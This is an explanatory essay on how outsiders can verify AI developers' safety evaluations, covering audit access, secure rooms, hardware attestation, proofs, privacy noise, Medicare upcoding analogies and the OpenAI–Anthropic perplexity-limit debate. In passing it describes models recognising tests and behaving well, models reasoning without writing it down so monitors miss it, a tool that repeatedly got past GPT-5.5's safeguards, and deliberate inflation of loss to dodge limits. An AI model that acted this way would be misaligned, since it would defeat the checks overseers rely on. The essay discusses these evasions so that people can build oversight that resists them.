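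Taking the safeguards off lets an evaluator measure what information a model can provide, and internal signals can make that measurement much more precise. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before producing one, and grey-box access can reveal these probabilities. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that option at least once. With the probabilities, the evaluator can read the 1-in-1,000 chance from a single attempt. Longer answers are harder to measure this way, because a model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways.

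Logs are the best protection against selective reporting, but evaluators often have to accept a company's word instead. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once told METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full transcripts, METR could have checked this claim and looked for tests that failed because of a broken tool or a badly written prompt.

An evaluator with access to the weights can train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, which is a direct check on weak elicitation. An evaluator with the training records can also search them for the questions in a published test, but a developer could train on reworded questions that a simple search would not find.

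An evaluator needs documents and interviews to find out why a company did something. Brundage and colleagues define a second assurance level, at which auditors read decision records and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. They expect these audits to catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but not secret training runs or sophisticated fraud.

Audits with deeper access cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for a second-level one, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, though they stress that these figures are very uncertain. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $5 million in a little over two hours, so time is a bigger obstacle than money. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues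 report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

### What an audit card discloses

A reader who sees only an evaluator's conclusion can't tell which of these kinds of access it had. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard form for this. The auditor would state:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
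- what they evaluated, and what changes would make the result out of date;
- how they ran the tests and interpreted the scores;
- what access, computing power, time and funding they had;
- how the company chose them and who paid;
- who reviewed the work, and how to report an error.

For each item, the auditor would also justify its choices and state its assumptions and the limits of the evidence.

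Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 against this list, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points. The reports did reasonably well at explaining what the evaluators tested, averaging 1.25, but averaged only 0.35 on access and resources, where 13 disclosed nothing. Seventeen disclosed nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Readers could guess this for the many reports in which developers tested their own models, but reports from METR and the UK's institute also scored zero on this item.

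The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more about their terms. An audit card gives readers specific claims to dispute, such as "full access" from an evaluator who had three days and no access to logs, but it still can't show that a disclosure is true.

### Secure rooms

The simplest way to protect secrets is to bring the auditor to the data. In company takeovers, a small "clean team" studies the target's confidential records in a closed environment, and its members stay out of decisions where the information could give someone an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same approach for AI, with auditors using monitored laptops, working on the company's premises, and dividing the secrets among them. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already work roughly this way.

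This kind of data room works today and needs no new technology, but the developer controls it. At Medicare, CMS staff review what researchers take out, and CMS is not the insurer whose coding the researchers are studying, whereas at an AI company the reviewer works for the company under examination. If the auditor runs tests on the company's computers, staff may also see the questions and train the next model on them. Having a regulator or another neutral body run the room would remove the reviewer's conflict of interest, and could keep the questions secret if the developer couldn't watch the tests.

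### Hardware that vouches for the test

Some processors can seal off a region of memory so that even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running safety tests in such a region. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions and the testing program, and neither can see what the other loaded. The hardware then signs a statement about the test, and both the statement and the result are published in a public registry.

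The statement depends on a digital fingerprint, a number calculated from the software and data in the sealed region. Changing even one of the model's weights would change the fingerprint. The processor signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the manufacturer's records to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signed fingerprint is evidence that the machine started with the approved software. The strength of this evidence depends on the chip's design, an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints, and trust in the manufacturer.

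This would have settled the argument over Llama 4, where Meta advertised one version's score and released another version, provided that the servers answering the public also reported their fingerprints. It would not fix a weak test, because the hardware would still certify the result of a hacking test that allowed far too few tokens. A developer could also run the test ten times and publish only one certified result, unless the registry recorded every run when it started.

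The method is still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used sealed regions on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that Anthropic doesn't sell. Charnock and colleagues say that all parties currently have to be online at the same time.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model. When the model answers a test question, the developer produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave that answer. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

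Producing the proof takes a lot of computing, because it has to cover every step of a very long calculation. If it took 1,000 times as much computing as running the model (an invented figure), the proof for a one-day test would take almost three years on the same machines. Charnock and colleagues conclude that tools of this kind need to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale.

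Random sampling could reduce the number of proofs needed. The developer would publish fingerprints of all its test answers, and the auditor would then pick some at random and demand proofs only for those. As with checking a system card for false claims, 59 random picks would probably be enough to catch a developer that had altered 5% of its answers. The developer would also have to fix in advance the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. Otherwise, the developer could generate each answer many times, keep the most reassuring one and correctly prove that the model had produced it.

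### When privacy protection hides failures

Logs of real conversations contain people's medical worries, legal problems and private quarrels. An auditor could publish only totals, but even totals can expose someone if an outsider compares two of them. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each figure. The rule is that for any result R, and any two sets of records that differ by one record,

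Pr(R with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(R without it)

A smaller ε means more noise and better protection. At ε = 0.1, including your conversation can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Each published figure uses part of a total privacy budget, so making one figure more accurate leaves less of the budget for the others.

Noise hides rare failures much better than common ones. At ε = 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to a count. An increase from 400 cases to 800 would still be clear, but an increase from 20 to 40 could easily be noise.

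A developer can exploit this. In Burnat and Davidson's three-harm example, the developer neglects the two harms that the auditor watches least, partly because of privacy noise. The auditor allocates 80% of the privacy budget to the most important harm. The figure for that harm then scores 0.91 for informativeness, where 1 is perfect, and the other two score 0.26.

An auditor can do better by anticipating how the developer will respond to the audit. In Burnat and Davidson's simulations, this reduced the remaining harm by 20% to 44% when some harms mattered more than others, and by 5% to 14% when all harms mattered equally. They weighted the harm by its importance and by how poorly the audit could detect it. They also show that a developer's reaction does not always make matters worse. These results are theoretical, and Burnat and Davidson note that they are not evidence that anyone already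 audits AI this way.

Their model also assumes that the regulator or a trusted service adds the noise, since a developer that controlled the noise could use it to hide any result it chose. A simpler remedy for the rest of the problem is to let auditors read exact figures inside a secure room and add noise only to what they publish. The developer then couldn't rely on the noise to hide failures from the auditors, although the public would still have to trust the auditors about the rare failures.

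### Who has a legal right to look?

The strongest powers belong to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses.

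The Code of Practice also promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for big jumps in ability, and white-box access when a release depends on the result. This is their interpretation and does not bind the Commission.

These rules don't help a university researcher who doubts a figure in a system card, because only the Commission can use the powers they grant. Article 40 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is a useful precedent. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to approved researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. A national regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data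 safe. A company may object that a request endangers its security or trade secrets, but it has to propose another way to provide the data.

A chatbot falls under this law only if it counts as one of those platforms or search engines, and the law wasn't written for system cards. AI lawmakers could copy its division of roles, in which the company supplies the data and somebody else decides who may study it. California's and New York's laws give outside researchers no comparable right.

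### Trade secrets, leaks and disputed results

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with access to a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. An evaluator who works with several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks by using temporary accounts, records of every file opened and contracts with penalties. They can also keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators study them through a controlled interface. Evaluators will still remember useful ideas they come across, but companies accept the same risk whenever they hire from a competitor.

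The security objection is stronger, because a model without safeguards could help an attacker, and so could a transcript that shows how to get around them. The best reply is to give outsiders only the access they need to check a particular claim. To check whether a developer discarded nine runs, they need the scores, settings and computing records, but usually not the dangerous answers. Checking whether the model can help design a pathogen requires much more access, which only a few vetted people should have.

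Companies may also fear that researchers will misuse what they find, for instance by publishing the three worst conversations out of a million. Medicare makes researchers describe their study before they get the data, so readers can compare the published results with the original plan. An AI regulator could ask for the same, along with a count of all the conversations the researchers examined. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions.

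Finally, a developer can reject an unwelcome result by arguing that the outsider tested the wrong thing, and sometimes it will be right. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the software around it condensed earlier steps to save space, so an evaluator who tested without this feature would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline test through Codex, the coding tool its customers use. Evaluators should also be free to build something stronger, as the UK's institute did when it used Codex to build a custom attack tool that repeatedly got past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

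The nursing homes made the same kind of objection when payroll records contradicted them, and the meal breaks show that the differences behind such objections can change a result by several percentage points. These objections are easier to deal with before anyone has seen a score. At that stage, the developer and the evaluator can agree on the model version, the interface, the tools and the token limit, and run a few harmless questions through both setups to check that the answers match. If the developer still disputes the result, the evaluator can repeat the test with the developer's settings and publish both scores.

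## Can safety measures be designed so that there is less to game?

Audits and data access can expose a misleading figure after someone has reported it. Medicare has also tried changing its payment formula so that inflated figures earn less.

### How Medicare changed its formula

The bluntest change is the across-the-board cut to risk scores, which CMS began in 2010 at 3.4% and has kept since 2018 at 5.9%, the lowest the law allows. Two insurers could each have patients who would average 1.00 under traditional Medicare's coding, but one codes the same way as traditional Medicare and the other codes in a way that raises its scores by 20%. After the cut, their average scores are 0.941 and 1.129. With a base payment of $12,000, the first insurer is underpaid by $708 per patient and the second is overpaid by $1,550. The cut also leaves the incentive to upcode almost intact, because a diagnosis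 worth $4,320 without the cut is still worth $4,065 with it.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake by assuming that every developer understates danger and adding ten points to all their danger scores. Honest developers would then look worse than they are, which would give them a reason to start understating danger too.

CMS made a more targeted change with V28, the revised formula it phased in between 2024 and 2026. It stopped paying for some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often, such as ordinary angina (chest pain from narrowed arteries), and gave related diagnoses the same weight. For an older patient living at home without low-income coverage, diabetes used to have a weight of 0.105, or 0.302 with lasting complications. Both now have a weight of 0.166. At a $12,000 base, recording complications used to add $2,364 a year and now adds nothing.

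V28 is the main reason MedPAC's estimate of coding intensity has fallen since 2023. But complications are expensive to treat, and a formula with fewer distinctions is worse at predicting costs. An insurer that attracts many people with advanced diabetes may now lose money on them.

In January 2026 CMS proposed that from 2027 it would ignore diagnoses that come only from chart reviews and that an insurer can't link to a particular visit. It expected this to lower payments by about 1.5%. Some of these diagnoses are real conditions that a doctor wrote down but nobody billed for. Insurers can also have someone record the same condition during a home visit, which still counts.

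### Pay less for what is easy to fake

Geruso and Layton concluded from their study of upcoding that payment formulas should take account of both how well a diagnosis predicts costs and how easily insurers can manipulate it. Easily manipulated diagnoses should carry less weight than their true cost would justify.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 members, of whom 100 have a hip fracture and 100 have mild depression, and each condition adds $4,000 to a patient's costs. A fracture shows up on an X-ray, so the insurer can't invent one, and the government can safely pay the full $4,000. Depression is often a matter of judgement. Assume that the insurer records 50 extra cases if the government pays in full, and half as many if it pays half:

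| Payment per case of depression | Extra cases recorded | Cost of the extra cases | Shortfall on each real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 50 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $2,000 | 25 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| $0 | 0 | $0 | $4,000 |

Halving the payment removes three-quarters of the waste, because the insurer records fewer extra cases and earns less on each. The government could make up the shortfall on the 100 real cases by paying $200 more for every member. That works for an average insurer, but one with 200 depressed members would still be $200,000 short, and one with none would be $200,000 ahead. Insurers would then have a reason to avoid depressed people. The best weight is therefore between zero and the full cost, and depends on how much extra coding by insurers the payment leads to.

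An AI regulator could give little weight to a multiple-choice test whose questions are widely available online, and more weight to a hands-on task that an outsider supervises. It could also make tests harder to manipulate.

### Making an AI test harder to game

A developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. Epoch AI keeps part of FrontierMath secret because OpenAI can see the rest. If a model did much worse on the secret part than on the rest, people would suspect it had been trained on the rest. Small secret sets give imprecise scores, though. On 50 questions, a model that can really solve 25% will typically score about six points too high or too low. Questions may also leak if the developer's own servers process them. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous ability from getting one by allowing the model too few tokens.

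Registering the plan beforehand prevents a company from choosing among its results. The developer would tell an outside body which version it will test, how many runs it will do, when it may discard a run and what score counts as a pass. In the earlier example of a model that lies slightly too often, registering a single run would cut its chance of passing from 82% to 16%. OpenAI did something similar when it fixed its main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. But xAI had published its limit before releasing Grok Code Fast 1, and exempted the model from it. Registration therefore needs someone other than the developer to rule on exceptions. It also has to happen early, or the company can try the test in private and register once it knows the result.

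If one organisation tests every company's models under the same protocol, no company can pick the most flattering setup. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR already runs its own tests on public models. But results for public models come too late to affect the decision to release them, and a common protocol can be unfair or too weak. For example, a shared protocol without the software that condensed GPT-5.5's earlier steps would have understated the model's hacking ability. The tester could run the common protocol for comparison and then do its best to draw out each model's full ability.

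Choosing a safety test by lottery can make it unprofitable to prepare for any particular one. Suppose passing is worth $4 million to a developer, and training a model to pass one test without making it safer costs $1 million. If the developer knows which test counts, it gains $3 million. If a regulator instead draws one of ten tests at random after the developer has sealed the model, preparing for one test is worth only $400,000 on average, less than it costs. The multitask model also supports hiding the choice of test, because in that model workers shift their effort towards whatever they know their employer measures. OpenAI's study of real conversations has some of this protection, because users chose the questions and the researchers graded 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

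The lottery fails if one trick works on all ten tests, as when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well. It would also be reckless to leave testing for biological weapons to chance, so the regulator should always run a biology test and randomly choose only the version. The versions need to be about equally hard, or passing will depend on which one is drawn.

Finally, developers could report how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities. A hacking score means little without the token limit used in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute published results at both of the limits it compared, so readers can see that scores were still rising as the limit increased. A developer can easily inflate a single figure for effort by using 50 million tokens on bad prompts. A curve of scores against tokens is more informative, though bad prompts could flatten it too.

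### OpenAI's proposed limit

A dispute in late 2026 shows how hard it is to choose a measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

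Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of writing, a stage called pretraining. To score it, they give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a 50% chance, its perplexity is 2 and its loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) is 0.69. Lower figures mean better predictions. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a figure of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and figures below 0.8 for its latest models. These appear to be losses. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%.

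The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining, so better prediction should lead to new and surprising abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, doesn't know what they will be, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is a good argument for the measure, because an ordinary safety test covers only dangers that someone has thought of.

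Pachocki wants companies not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until people can understand and monitor models better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides some evidence that perplexity is relevant. It compiles results in which models with lower perplexity could do more work without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading it.

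### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for what finished models can do. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures. The last two columns of this table apply two invented limits, a loss below 0.88 and a capability score above 145:

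| Model | Loss | Capability score | Over the loss limit? | Over the capability limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | No | No |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 (0.876) | 137 | Yes | No |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had anticipated this objection. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds four problems with the proposal in the original essay, and this is one of them. The proposal also mentions "other measurements", so Kaplan's evidence counts more against a limit on loss alone than against Pachocki's full idea.

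In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the leading edge (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect.

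According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, the second drawback Kaplan names is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on text that contains one but could be extremely capable.

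A subtler version would be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to assign a probability of one in a million to 1% of the tokens, which it used to predict with a probability of 50%. The loss rises by

0.01 × (ln 1,000,000 − ln 2) ≈ 0.13

to 0.83, so on paper the model looks less advanced than OpenAI's newest ones. A little extra training could later undo the change. Larsen and colleagues think auditors who read the training code and data would probably notice gross cheating, but warn that it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

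Even honest companies can get different figures for the same ability. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, a company that splits it into 1,000 tokens will report a loss of 0.90 per token, and one that splits it into 1,200 will report 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this if both companies used the same text.

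The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. The eye clinic shifted its effort in the same way when it cut follow-up appointments to see more new patients. Kaplan thinks the added reinforcement learning could make models more likely to depart from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

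### How much weight should perplexity carry?

Geruso and Layton's principle implies that a high loss should count for little as evidence that a model is safe to build. A developer can easily fake it without losing sales, because customers never use the model in the form it has after pretraining. A company that understated the ability of its finished product, by contrast, would have to explain the difference to its customers. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, except through deliberate sabotage on a known set of text, but a binding limit would give developers a reason to do that.

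Developers facing a limit have no reason to fake a low loss, however, and according to Kaplan, a model's loss usually indicates its minimum capabilities but not its maximum. Regulators could therefore require the safeguards when loss is low without exempting a company when loss is high. If crossing either limit in the table triggered the safeguards, both o3 and GPT-4.5 would have to wait, and a developer would need to disguise two measures to avoid them. The drawback is that GPT-4.5 would have to wait while o1, which scored higher, would not.

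Kaplan's alternatives can also be gamed. Kaplan would track loss alongside the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Weak elicitation lowers measured capability, a model that recognises tests can distort the results on evading monitoring, and the reported speedup depends on what a company counts as research done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already reported related figures, along with how the company divides its computing power. The division of computing power may deserve the most weight when a company rents its computers, because an auditor can compare it with the cloud provider's invoices.

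Who does the measuring matters as much as the choice of measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of unseen text for its figures. An outside body could choose a larger secret sample, run every company's pretrained model on it and inspect how the company had trained the model. A high loss would then be much better evidence. Kaplan wants outside auditors to work within the companies and verify the figures for unreleased models. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman do not name anyone to check compliance, and do not set the first limit or a penalty for crossing it.
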